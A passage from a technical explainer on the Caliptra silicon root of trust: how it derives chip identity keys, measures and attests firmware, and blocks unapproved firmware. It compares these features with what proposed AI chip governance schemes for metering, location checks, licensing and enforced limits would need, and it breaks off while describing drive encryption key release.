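# What chip attestation provides and what AI chip governance needs: Caliptra, metering, location checks, licensing and enforced limits

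## Background: roots of trust and the proposals for governing AI chips

Caliptra is an open-source design for a security block that chip makers can build into data centre processors. It gives a chip an identity that outsiders can check, records the chip's firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages its components) and signs reports of both. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group under the Linux Foundation, hosts it. The founders wanted data centre operators to be able to check the devices they buy.

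Researchers and legislators want more than this from the chips that train and run AI models. Under their proposals, a chip would count its computation, give evidence of its location, run at full speed only with a valid licence, or stay within a built-in limit. Some of the proposals name Caliptra as a starting point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme by Petrie and colleagues that puts a trusted "guarantee processor" between an AI chip and the outside world. They recommend basing that processor on Caliptra or OpenTitan, a comparable open design. The recommendation does not settle how much of the processor's job Caliptra already does and how much remains to be built.

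### Firmware, hashes, signatures and the root of trust

An accelerator is a processor built for AI computation, such as a data centre GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). Leading developers use very large numbers of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Besides its arithmetic units, each accelerator has small controllers that start it up, set its speed and voltage, and manage its memory and its links to other chips. These controllers run software called firmware. Manufacturers update the firmware after sale to fix faults, but the ability to update it also gives attackers a way in, because whoever replaces the firmware controls the chip at a level below all its other software.

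Two cryptographic tools help to detect such a replacement. A hash is a short number, usually 32 to 64 bytes long, that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature shows who approved a file. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is any good.

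A chip can use these tools to check its firmware in stages, with each piece checking the next before handing over control. Nothing on the chip checks the first piece, which is called the root of trust. It is usually a small program fixed in the silicon at manufacture, together with a secret unique to that chip. If the root of trust doesn't work correctly, none of the later checks can be relied on, so designers try to keep it small enough to examine thoroughly.

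Secure boot, measured boot and attestation use the same tools for different purposes, and the project's introductory slides, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, list them as separate functions. If someone replaces the firmware that manages a GPU's power supply with an altered version, secure boot checks that version for a valid signature, finds none, and refuses to run it. Measured boot computes and stores a hash of the altered version and lets the firmware run. Attestation sends the stored hashes to an outside party, the verifier, in a report that the chip signs with its private key. The verifier compares them with the hashes of the genuine firmware and finds the mismatch. Any response, such as taking the server off the network or withholding a decryption key, happens outside the chip.

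All three have gaps that matter for governance. Secure boot accepts old firmware with a known flaw, because the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid. Preventing this requires rollback protection, which stops a device from returning to an earlier version. Measured boot and attestation cover the firmware the chip started with, but not the computation it ran afterwards. A signature on a reading proves only which chip sent it, even if the reading is false. O'Gara and colleagues warn that, in general, the output of a secure signing module can't be trusted if the information going in is corrupt, even when the module processes it correctly.

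### Where Caliptra came from

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that Facebook started in 2011 to share hardware designs, announced Caliptra in October 2022 with version 0.5 of its specification. At the launch, AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, said that the companies had been heading towards "a number of bifurcated solutions", according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust*. Chip makers' roots of trust differed in their security properties, and the industry had worked around the differences by adding another root of trust on the motherboard, according to the Open Compute Project's announcement.

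According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, an attacker with reasonable skill can defeat the checks of a root of trust on a separate motherboard chip by using an interposer, a device inserted into the wiring that carries firmware to the processor. A root of trust inside the processor is much harder to get around. There was also commercial pressure, because cloud companies had begun to sell confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data hidden even from the company running the server. This requires evidence that each chip is trustworthy.

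The project's roadmap dates version 1.0, which provided identity, measurement and attestation, to February 2024. Version 2.0, dated April 2025, added a larger subsystem with its own controller for firmware specific to each chip, and version 2.1 followed in September 2025. Anyone may contribute code or build Caliptra into a product, but the four founding companies make up the technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. A major addition to the shared design for AI governance would need the approval of that committee, whose members include Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI accelerators.

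The CHIPS Alliance specification describes its scope as "deliberately minimalistic", on the reasoning that chip makers will adopt a narrow security block sooner and more uniformly than a broad one. It covers data centre devices such as CPUs, GPUs, storage drives and network cards. Its use cases concern supply-chain security. A manufacturer should be able to vouch that a device runs genuine firmware. The device's owner should be able to ensure that only authorised updates are installed, configure the security block, and control the chip's transitions between life-cycle stages, for example into a state that permits debugging. The specification does not cover more advanced applications.

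An operator who checks incoming network cards for tampered firmware wants accurate results, but a company that has smuggled accelerators or trained a model it was supposed to report wants false ones, and it has the chips in its own building.

### Four things governments might want from a chip

Ansari counts 20 hardware mechanisms in the governance literature and sorts them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Many, such as the billing records that cloud companies already keep, need no change to the accelerator. Four functions need support from the chip itself. Metering and location verification produce evidence, while licensing and enforced limits restrict what the chip can do.

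Metering means keeping a trustworthy count of the computation a chip has done. Its most immediate use is in domestic rules that depend on the size of a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers), and places extra duties on its developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations until it was revoked in January 2025. Ansari finds that neither included an independent technical check on the figures developers report. A signed count from every chip in a training run could provide that check if the developer could not leave some chips out.

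Location verification means obtaining evidence of where a chip is, mainly to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because it rests on statistical models built from detected cases. A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to combat diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool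 To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Licensing here means a digital permission that the chip reads, separate from the export licence a government grants. The chip works at full speed only while it holds an unexpired signed licence. It doesn't need a permanent network connection, so this is usually called offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest it for exports to countries where theft or resale is likely, because a diverted chip would lose much of its value when its licence ran out. A domestic regulator could also make renewal conditional on safety standards, and several governments could issue licences jointly under an international agreement. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, in which customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a processor they already have.

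An enforced limit is a technical bound that the chip applies on its own, for example on its speed or on the number of other chips it can connect to. The argument for limiting connections is that developers train the largest models on many accelerators that exchange data at high speed. Chips confined to small groups could still run finished models and train modest ones, but they would be poorly suited to a supercomputer. Such limits might apply to exports, or to rival states that have agreed to restrain themselves but do not trust each other's assurances. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a state that suspects a rival of cheating has reason to race ahead as well, and that verifiable compliance would weaken that motive. Applying limits on the chip also reduces the information that a regulator needs to receive.

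Functions that restrict a chip meet the strongest opposition. Nvidia says "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research on all four, recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a US National Security Agency design that would have let government agencies listen to telephone calls. Fears about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology prevented its wide adoption. They also note that whoever can switch off large numbers of AI chips becomes a target for attackers, which is a separate risk from how that body might use the power itself.

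The Chip Security Act, the bill in the US Congress closest to this subject, would require evidence about chips rather than limits on their use. The Commerce Department would have to make exporters of advanced AI chips track where the chips are or keep a monitored inventory of them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, maintains that it forbids kill switches, but the clause the group quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The bill also does not necessarily require anything new on the chip. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems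 With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), counts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism, alongside software, firmware and hardware.

### What a governance function needs

O'Gara and colleagues list the hardware such schemes would use, including key-storage modules, meters, counters, protected memory and tamper-resistant enclosures. Judging by what each part does, a governance function needs some or all of six things.

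The first is identity. A report or licence has to belong to one particular chip, so in practice the chip has to hold a private key that nobody can copy. If an owner could copy the key to another device, that device could answer a location check from a permitted country while the chip ran somewhere else.

Something also has to observe the relevant fact, such as the number of operations performed, the distance to a known server or the set of chips at the other end of a cable. Current accelerators already have performance counters for many such quantities. Engineers use them to find faults and tune programs. Users can reset these counters, which is harmless for those purposes but makes them unsuitable for governance.

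Some functions also need memory that survives a reset. Otherwise, someone could keep a count low indefinitely by repeatedly cutting the power. The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value without power. It can store the total number of operations, or the number of the last licence used so that the chip rejects an old licence if it is reused.

Restricting a chip also requires a rule and a way to enforce it on the chip. The rule might be an expiry date or a maximum number of connections, and the chip must be able to verify that the rule is genuine, normally by checking a regulator's signature. A circuit might enforce the rule by slowing the clock, closing a link or stopping the arithmetic units. If the security block has no control over the parts that do the computing, it can detect that a licence has expired but cannot restrict the chip.

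The last requirement is resistance to attacks by the chip's holder, who may have years of private access to the hardware and a strong reason to falsify the result.

The table shows what each function needs. "Memory" means values that change during the chip's life, while the fixed secret behind the chip's identity is listed under "identity". The location entry assumes the common method, in which outside servers time the chip's replies to their signals. It also assumes that people impose any penalty for a chip being in the wrong place.

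| Function | Identity | Observation | Memory that survives a reset | Rule | Means of acting on the chip | Resistance to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Yes | Computation done | Running total | No | No | Yes |
| Location verification | Yes | Reply times, which outside servers measure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Licensing | Yes | Use, or time elapsed | Last licence used, allowance left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
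| Enforced limits | For limits on cluster size | Speed, or chips connected | If the limit can change | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The functions also depend on one another. A licence for a fixed amount of computation relies on a meter, so anyone who can falsify the meter can use more computation than the licence allows. A licence that ends on a given date doesn't need a meter, but it needs a clock that the chip's holder cannot turn back. An adjustable limit needs a record of its latest setting, because otherwise the holder could restore an older, looser limit whose signature is still valid.

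## How Caliptra identifies a chip and reports what it booted

While a chip starts up, Caliptra computes a series of signing keys from a secret unique to that chip. The later keys also depend on the firmware, so a signature made with one of these later keys can show both which chip produced a report and which firmware that chip had loaded.

The method follows DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from an industry body, the Trusted Computing Group. It uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and some data and returns a number of fixed length. The same inputs always give the same result. Nobody can compute the result without the key, or work back from the result to the key.

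At each stage of start-up, Caliptra puts the current secret and a description of the next stage through HMAC. The output is the next stage's secret, which DICE calls a compound device identifier (CDI). Caliptra then derives a pair of signing keys, one private and one public, from each CDI. Leaving out some fixed text labels, the chain is:

```
CDI_IDevID = HMAC(device secret, fixed label)
CDI_LDevID = HMAC(CDI_IDevID, owner's random data)
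CDI_FMC    = HMAC(CDI_LDevID, hash of first firmware and security state)
CDI_RT     = HMAC(CDI_FMC, hash of runtime firmware)
CDI_leaf   = HMAC(CDI_RT, measurements of the rest of the chip)
```

### The keys in order

The device secret comes from a 512-bit seed stored in scrambled form in the chip's fuses, which can be written only once. At power-on, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the seed with a built-in key, derives the first CDI from it and erases the unscrambled copy. The secrets sit in a key vault, which CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* describes as 24 slots that the cryptographic circuits can use but Caliptra's own processor cannot read. Firmware can request a signature with the key in a given slot, but it can't copy the key out. This protects the key against software; a later section covers physical extraction.

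In passive mode, where the rest of the chip boots itself, the manufacturer generates the seed outside Caliptra and programs it into the fuses, so a careless or dishonest factory could keep a copy. In subsystem mode, Caliptra can generate the seed with its own random number generator.

The first signing key is the initial device identity, or IDevID. Caliptra's boot ROM, a program fixed in the silicon, derives it from the device secret. At the factory, the ROM outputs a certificate request containing the public key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to that device. The certificate expires on December 31, 9999, and the manufacturer can't renew it with a new key because the key is derived from the chip's fuses.

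The certificate is only as reliable as the process that produced it. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that with Caliptra 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the signing server could request a certificate for their own key and so impersonate a chip. In version 2.0, the ROM adds a code to the request, computed with a secret from the manufacturer, so the server can detect a substituted request.

The second signing key, the local device identity or LDevID, lets the owner refresh the chip's identity. The key depends on random data that the owner can burn into two 16-byte slots. Filling a slot gives the chip a new LDevID at its next reset. The IDevID key signs a certificate for the LDevID key, and the ROM then erases the IDevID private key, which is unavailable until the next power-on.

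This arrangement protects a buyer against someone who copied the device secret before delivery. The thief can compute the IDevID, but not an LDevID that depends on data added later at the buyer's site. The buyer registers the new LDevID when installing the chip and rejects any other after that. The protection fails if the thief can interfere with that first registration, because the IDevID signature alone no longer proves which LDevID is genuine.

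A regulator distrusts the chip's owner, so it could identify the chip by the manufacturer's certificate for the IDevID, which the owner cannot alter. It could also allow for changes to the LDevID, which can happen at most twice. Caliptra copies the manufacturer's serial number into the certificates for the LDevID and the firmware keys, so changing the LDevID does not hide which chip is reporting.

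Caliptra's own firmware has two parts, each with a key. The ROM starts a small program called the first mutable code (FMC), which starts the runtime firmware, which answers requests for as long as the chip is on. The ROM makes the FMC's key, AliasFMC, by putting CDI_LDevID through HMAC with data that include the hash of the FMC, its version number, the keys that signed it and whether the debugging port is locked. The ROM then signs a certificate for AliasFMC with the LDevID key, erases the LDevID private key and hands control to the FMC. The FMC likewise derives CDI_RT, signs a certificate for the runtime firmware's key, AliasRT, and passes CDI_RT and AliasRT to the runtime firmware without passing on its own secrets.

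The last key covers the rest of the chip. A service in the runtime firmware, the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), derives keys for the chip's other components. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0*, DPE combines CDI_RT with the stored measurements and derives a "leaf" key from the result. It signs the requested data with this key, then erases the key. The AliasRT key signs the leaf key's certificate, which lists up to 24 measurements. From version 2.0, certificates carry two signatures, one conventional and one meant to withstand quantum computers.

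### Why changed firmware gets a different key

Suppose an attacker alters one byte of the runtime firmware and gets Caliptra to run it despite the signature check that normally prevents this. The altered file has a different hash, so the FMC computes a different CDI_RT, which changes AliasRT and every leaf key. The altered firmware can't recover the old keys because computing them requires CDI_FMC, which the FMC does not pass to it.

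The attacker can still sign reports with the new keys, but the FMC has already issued a certificate for those keys that contains the hash of the altered firmware. To pass as the genuine version, the altered firmware would need a certificate with a false hash, signed by a key it can't use. The same applies at each earlier stage. Each program measures its successor before the successor runs, so the successor can't interfere with the measurement.

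Genuine updates also change the keys, so a verifier follows the certificates from the manufacturer down to the leaf and compares the hash in each with a list of approved firmware, rather than keeping a list of expected signing keys. Anyone can inspect the source code behind an approved hash of Caliptra's own firmware, but a regulator would normally have to ask the manufacturer what a hash of a proprietary accelerator's firmware stands for.

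Opening the debugging port makes Caliptra clear its secrets and replace the device secret with a publicly known value, so a chip in this state can't sign with its normal identity.

### Measurement registers

A certificate describes the firmware at one moment, but data centre operators also update firmware on running chips to avoid downtime. To record these changes, Caliptra has 32 platform configuration registers (PCRs) of 384 bits each. Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register by this rule:

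```
new value = SHA-384(old value || measurement)
```

A register starts at zero when the chip powers on. After measurements a and c, it contains SHA-384(SHA-384(0 || a) || c), where SHA-384 is a hash function with a 384-bit output and || means that the hardware joins the values end to end. A different order or an extra measurement would give a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to return the register to an earlier value by adding another measurement.

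Caliptra records its current FMC and runtime firmware in PCR0 and PCR2, and keeps a cumulative record of every version since power-on in PCR1 and PCR3. The rest of the chip records its boot measurements in PCR31 and can extend PCR4 to PCR30 with other data. Firmware can reset an unlocked register to zero, so the ROM locks the registers that hold the FMC's history and the chip's boot measurements until the next power cycle.

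Nobody can recover the list of measurements from the final hash, so the verifier also needs a log of them. The verifier repeats the calculation with the logged measurements and compares the result with the register. The log needs no protection because a missing or altered entry makes the two values differ.

Caliptra adds a counter of restarts and updates for the chip's other components. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a component boots firmware A, restarts once, updates to firmware B and then restarts twice. The log has two entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2, and the counter stands at 4. The verifier can use these to reconstruct the sequence A, A, B, B, B and check it against the cumulative measurement.

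The registers and these counters reset when the power is cut, so they can't keep the lasting total needed for metering or the record of used licences needed for licensing. Caliptra's fuses keep their values without power, but they hold keys, settings and minimum firmware versions, and each fuse can be changed in only one direction.

### Booting in passive mode

Caliptra's own firmware is a small part of what an accelerator loads. For everything else in passive mode, Caliptra depends on the surrounding chip to supply the measurements. Passive mode is the only mode in Caliptra 1.x and one of two in 2.x. (In the other, subsystem mode, Caliptra also authorises the chip's other firmware before it runs.) The boot proceeds as follows:

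1. The power-on circuit starts the chip's own boot ROM and Caliptra's ROM. Caliptra's ROM derives the IDevID and LDevID keys and signals that it is ready.
2. The chip's ROM fetches the first piece of firmware. If this belongs to the chip and not to Caliptra, the chip's ROM hashes it and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it. The command for this is called "stash measurement".
3. The chip's boot code continues in this way until it reaches Caliptra's firmware, which it places in a shared memory buffer called the mailbox. Caliptra's ROM checks the firmware's signatures, measures it and starts it.
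4. Each further piece of the chip's firmware fetches, checks and hashes the next one, and deposits the hash with Caliptra before running it.
5. Caliptra's runtime firmware passes the deposited measurements to DPE and can then answer requests for signed reports.

Before its own firmware runs, Caliptra can store at most eight measurements from the chip. According to the ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance, a ninth causes a fatal error. The main specification requires attestation to stay off until the next power cycle if the chip exceeds the limit. The command that turns attestation off replaces the current CDI with zeros and derives a new key from them, so any later report fails the certificate check. If a design loads more than eight pieces of code or sensitive configuration at this stage, the chip maker would have to start Caliptra's firmware earlier or combine several items under one hash.

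The stash command carries a 48-byte measurement, a short label and some version information, but not the firmware itself, so Caliptra cannot recompute the hash. If the chip loads an altered version of the firmware that manages its power supply but sends the hash of the genuine version, Caliptra signs a report that lists the genuine one. CHIPS Alliance includes manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip in its table of threats but leaves the countermeasure entry blank.

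The chip's holder can't easily exploit this at the first step, because the boot ROM is fixed in silicon and records the altered hash if the holder changes the firmware it loads. Later steps are more exposed. Suppose the manufacturer has signed a boot loader with an undiscovered flaw. The holder can start the genuine loader, use the flaw to take control of it, load altered power-management firmware and record the genuine firmware's hash instead. The report correctly lists the flawed loader, but no later measurement can be trusted. A verifier can't distinguish this report from an accurate one until the flaw becomes public, when it can start rejecting any report that lists that loader.

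For a chip's handling of its own firmware, Caliptra versions 1.0 and 1.1 require only that the chip supply a measurement of each piece before running it, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1*. Building a secure environment around that step is up to the chip maker. Older systems also depend on early boot code. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that in servers with a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip that also stores measurements, early firmware usually takes the first measurements.

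### A worked verification

CHIPS Alliance gives an example with three versions of Caliptra's runtime firmware. Versions A and C are presumed good, and version B is known to be bad. To check that a chip has not run B since power-on, a remote verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once, and receives six pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | What it proves | What the proof relies on |
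|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's certificate for the IDevID key, and the IDevID key's certificate for the LDevID key | The chip is a genuine product of that manufacturer | The factory's procedures and the secrecy of the device secret |
| LDevID key's certificate for AliasFMC | Which FMC started, and in what security state | Caliptra's ROM |
| AliasFMC key's certificate for AliasRT | Which runtime firmware is running now | The FMC |
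| AliasRT key's certificate for the leaf key | The value of PCR3, and the measurements deposited by the rest of the chip | The runtime firmware and, for the deposited measurements, the chip's boot code |
| Log of the measurements in PCR3 | Which runtime versions have started since power-on | The hash function; the log itself may come from anyone |
| Nonce signed with the leaf key | The report is new and matches the current measurements | The runtime firmware, which allows the leaf key to sign only while its measurements are current |

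An owner who has registered the chip can replace the manufacturer's certificate with one of their own, for either the IDevID or the LDevID key.

The verifier has to check the evidence in order. It first establishes that the chip is genuine and that the FMC is an approved version. It then checks which runtime firmware is running. If it is B, the verifier stops, because B might misreport PCR3's value. If it is A or C, the verifier can accept the reported value and compare it with the log.

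Suppose the chip started with A and is now running C. Let a, b and c stand for the measurements of the three versions, ignoring the firmware manifest, which the FMC also records. If the operator updated directly from A to C, the register contains:

```
SHA-384(SHA-384(0 || a) || c)
```

If the chip passed through B on the way, it contains:

```
SHA-384(SHA-384(SHA-384(0 || a) || b) || c)
```

A dishonest operator could send a log that lists only A and C. The verifier would calculate the first value from that log but find the second in the certificate, so it would reject the report. Version B could not have prevented this, because the FMC extended PCR3 before B started and B could not undo it. But B could have altered the measurements of the chip's other components, because the runtime firmware keeps them in ordinary memory. The verifier can rely on those measurements only after it has ruled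 out B.

The last check compares the signed nonce with the one the verifier sent. Without this check, the operator could save a good report and resend it after loading B.

The result covers only the time since the last power-on. An operator could run B for a week, cut the power, start A and pass the check, because cutting the power erases the registers. The six pieces of evidence include neither the time of the last power-on nor a count of earlier ones. Frequent challenges would leave less time for such a switch, but the verifier would also have to treat every missed reply as suspicious. The example concerns Caliptra's own firmware, which Caliptra measures itself. A similar claim about an accelerator's firmware would also depend on the chip's boot code.

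Caliptra also offers a simpler report that doesn't use the leaf key but has the same limits. The hardware hashes all 32 registers together with a 32-byte nonce, and a separate key signs the result.

### What a valid report leaves open

The main specification describes all of Caliptra's uses as "control plane services, useful to power on a system or start a task". The control plane is the slow channel that starts and configures a chip, while the data path carries the data it computes on. CHIPS Alliance states that Caliptra does not have to support high-speed traffic encryption or any other data-path function. A chip maker can follow the full specification without letting Caliptra observe the arithmetic units or the links to other chips.

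Caliptra has a single 32-bit processor, and its developers expect it to occupy less than one square millimetre of a large chip. Other components send it commands through its mailbox, where one component at a time locks the buffer, writes a command and waits for the reply. This design can sign a report or check a piece of firmware, but it could not keep up with the data passing through an accelerator.

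A valid report doesn't show what the chip computed after it started. One chip could be training a large model while another forecasts the weather, and their reports could be identical. The report also doesn't show how much either chip computed, because none of the registers counts operations. An accelerator's firmware could write a hash of its usage record into one of the spare registers. Anyone checking Caliptra's signed report could then detect later changes to the record, but not whether it was false from the start.

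The report also doesn't identify who was using the chip. The AliasFMC certificate does include a hash of the owner's public key, which is used to check that the owner approved Caliptra's firmware. In a cloud data centre, that key would normally belong to the operator, so the hash would not identify the customer who rented the chip or anyone the customer gave access to.

The signed nonce shows that the chip answered, but not where it was. A company could receive the challenge on a server in a permitted country, forward it to a chip elsewhere and return the chip's genuine reply. Detecting this requires measuring time or distance, and the attestation report contains neither measurement.

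A firmware hash shows which version the chip loaded, but not whether that version works correctly. In *Mjolnir* (2026), MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues used AI agents to search for bugs in Caliptra and two other open-source security projects. Caliptra's maintainers confirmed 37 previously unknown security-relevant bugs in its runtime firmware. A chip running the affected firmware would still have produced valid reports, because the code matched its approved hash.

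MacDonald and colleagues' count of 37 includes missing safeguards that matter only to an attacker with some further capability, and they did not require a demonstrated attack on real hardware. Some bugs of this kind are serious, though. In an earlier case they describe, the runtime firmware accepted certain mailbox commands without checking the sender's privileges or the memory address supplied, which could let an unprivileged component read or write memory it should not reach. More bugs probably remain, because in a separate test on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, the system found 17 with the stronger of two AI models and 10 with the other.

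Caliptra's maintainers can fix a flaw in the runtime firmware with an update, and verifiers can then stop accepting the old firmware's hash. A flaw in the boot ROM or the circuit design remains in every chip already made.

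## What Caliptra can already refuse to run or release

Caliptra is only partly passive. Every version refuses to run Caliptra's own firmware unless the right parties have signed it. Since version 2.0, Caliptra can also control whether the rest of the chip's firmware may run, and since version 2.1 it can withhold the key that makes a storage drive readable. These functions are the closest the existing design comes to licensing and enforced limits, which would also restrict what a chip can do.

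### Signatures, revoked keys and old versions

Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner. The vendor's signature shows that the firmware is genuine. The owner, usually the company that runs the data centre, signs the versions it has approved for its machines.

The public keys for checking these signatures arrive with the firmware, so an attacker could try to supply their own. To prevent this, Caliptra's boot ROM hashes the vendor's keys and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses. It then confirms that the key has not been revoked, verifies both signatures, compares each part of the firmware with a signed table of hashes, and checks the version number. If a check fails at power-on, Caliptra signals a fatal error and does not start the firmware.

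The owner's key is less firmly fixed. If the owner has burned a hash of the key into the fuses, Caliptra accepts only that key. If those fuses are blank, CHIPS Alliance designed Caliptra to accept whichever owner key comes with the firmware and keep it until the power goes off. A thief who takes a chip with blank owner fuses can therefore act as its owner, but can't run Caliptra firmware that the vendor hasn't signed.

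A stolen vendor key would let the thief sign malicious firmware that passes every check. Caliptra therefore supports several vendor keys, each with a fuse that can be burned to revoke it. Four are conventional keys, and either four or 32 more are meant to withstand quantum computers. The chip's owner can burn a revocation fuse while the chip is running, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025).

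Caliptra's rollback protection can block a flawed release without revoking the key that signed it, which would invalidate everything else the vendor signed with that key. The signed firmware header includes a security version number, and fuses in the chip store the lowest number Caliptra will accept. Caliptra refuses firmware with a lower number, even if its signatures are valid, and the minimum can only rise.

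CHIPS Alliance requires each of these counters to reach at least 64 and expects chip makers to use them sparingly. 64 steps are plenty for blocking the occasional serious flaw, but a governance rule that used one step a week would exhaust them in about 15 months.

These protections also depend on the chip's holder cooperating. Someone has to burn the fuses on each chip, and a company that wants to keep exploiting a flaw can decline the update that would raise the chip's counter. A verifier can detect this because the certificate for the AliasFMC key (the key of Caliptra's first updatable program) lists both the firmware's version number and the minimum set in the fuses. Chip makers that handle rollback elsewhere can burn another fuse to turn off Caliptra's protection. The same certificate contains a hash that covers this setting, so a verifier could reject chips with the protection turned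 off.

### How subsystem mode authorises the chip's other firmware

Later releases of Caliptra 1.x could check the rest of the chip's firmware but could not block it from running. The chip gives Caliptra a manifest, a signed list of the hashes of approved firmware files, and queries Caliptra about each file before running it. Caliptra reports whether the file is approved. CHIPS Alliance states that version 1.x cannot enforce the result, because the chip's own root of trust controls whether Caliptra receives the manifest and whether the chip acts on the result.

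Subsystem mode gives Caliptra control of the boot. It adds a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the chip maker's firmware and manages resets, settings and security policy across the chip. The MCU has no cryptographic circuits and has to use Caliptra for every security check. The boot proceeds as follows:

1. The MCU starts from its own boot ROM, prepares the chip and releases Caliptra from reset.
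2. A management controller on the server's motherboard sends Caliptra's firmware to the chip. Caliptra's ROM checks it and starts it.
3. The management controller sends the manifest. Caliptra verifies its signatures and records a measurement of it.
4. The management controller sends the MCU's main firmware. Caliptra writes this into memory that the MCU can't yet read or write, hashes it there, and looks for the hash in the manifest.
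5. If the hash matches, Caliptra sets a "GO" bit in a register. The MCU's ROM, which has been waiting for this bit, resets the MCU and runs the new firmware.
6. The MCU fetches firmware for the chip's other controllers. It passes each file to Caliptra for hashing and tells Caliptra which GO bit belongs to it. Caliptra sets the bit only if the hash matches the manifest.

Compromised boot code can give Caliptra a false hash in passive mode. In subsystem mode, Caliptra computes the hash itself, so it finds no match for an altered file's hash and leaves the GO bit unset.

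This works best for the MCU's own firmware, because Caliptra controls the memory until the check is finished. For the other controllers, the MCU either streams the file through Caliptra's hashing circuit or stores it and tells Caliptra where to read it. A compromised MCU might submit the genuine file for hashing and then load an altered one, unless the chip's design prevents this. For updates to a running chip, CHIPS Alliance recommends fixing the storage address in the signed manifest instead of letting the MCU choose it.

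Each GO bit also drives a physical wire that leaves Caliptra. A chip designer can connect the wire to a circuit that stops a controller from executing anything in its memory until the wire is on. CHIPS Alliance calls this "hardened logic". The designer can also leave out the circuit and rely on the MCU's firmware to keep an unapproved file from running, since the firmware may learn the result by reading the register or Caliptra's reply. The specification forbids the chip to run a file before Caliptra authorises it, but lets the designer choose how to enforce this.

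### Who writes the manifest

The manifest can list up to 127 files. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*, which defines the format, gives each file an entry with its hash, its address in memory and the GO bit it controls. The manifest also has its own version number, with a separate fuse counter to stop the chip from accepting an old manifest.

A manifest entry can include a flag that makes Caliptra skip the hash comparison for that file. Caliptra therefore may not check all the firmware on a chip that uses subsystem mode. To find out, a verifier would need to obtain the manifest, confirm that it matches the recorded measurement and look for that flag.

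The owner must always sign the manifest, but the vendor can waive its own signature on the list by signing a statement that Caliptra need not check for it. From then on, the owner alone decides which firmware the chip accepts. That suits a cloud company that wants full control of its hardware, but it would defeat an export rule meant to restrain the owner. A rule based on the manifest would have to require the vendor's signature for every chip it covered.

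### Debug access and retirement

Engineers investigating a fault can use a debugging port to halt a processor and change its memory. An attacker with the same access could bypass the checks above, so Caliptra imposes a penalty for opening the port.

Getting access to a finished chip in subsystem mode requires someone to switch on a dedicated input pin before the subsystem leaves reset. Caliptra's hardware then erases the working copies of its secrets. Caliptra sends a random challenge, which the requester must sign with keys whose hashes are already in the fuses. There are eight levels of access by default, each with its own keys. The first opens Caliptra and the MCU, and chip designers decide what the others open on the rest of the chip.

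The original secrets remain in the fuses, so the chip recovers its identity after a full power cycle with debugging off. Losing the identity in the meantime protects everyone who relies on the chip's reports, but it does not disable the accelerator. CHIPS Alliance does not require a chip with an open debugging port to stop computing.

A device can also be permanently disabled. The subsystem records its lifecycle stage in fuses, and the last stage, "scrap", switches off all functions, including the execution of any program. The change doesn't require the owner's consent, but someone must switch on a physical pin, so a regulator couldn't trigger it remotely. CHIPS Alliance describes it as a deliberate end-of-life step, not a response to attacks.

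### Releasing a drive's encryption key

The closest precedent for withholding a capability comes from data storage. Version 2.1 of the Caliptra subsystem includes an optional feature, OCP L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), which Microsoft developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. Cloud companies usually destroy old drives because they do not trust the drives to erase customers' data. The feature is meant to make erasure trustworthy enough for companies to reuse the drives.

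A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores with a media key, and without that key the contents are useless. In an ordinary drive, the drive's firmware handles the key, so a bug there can expose it. With L.O.C.K., only Caliptra can read the key and load it into the circuit that encrypts and decrypts the data. To do so, Caliptra has to combine several other keys. In simplified form, with KDF standing for a function that derives one key from others:

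```
epoch key    = KDF(hard epoch key, soft epoch key)
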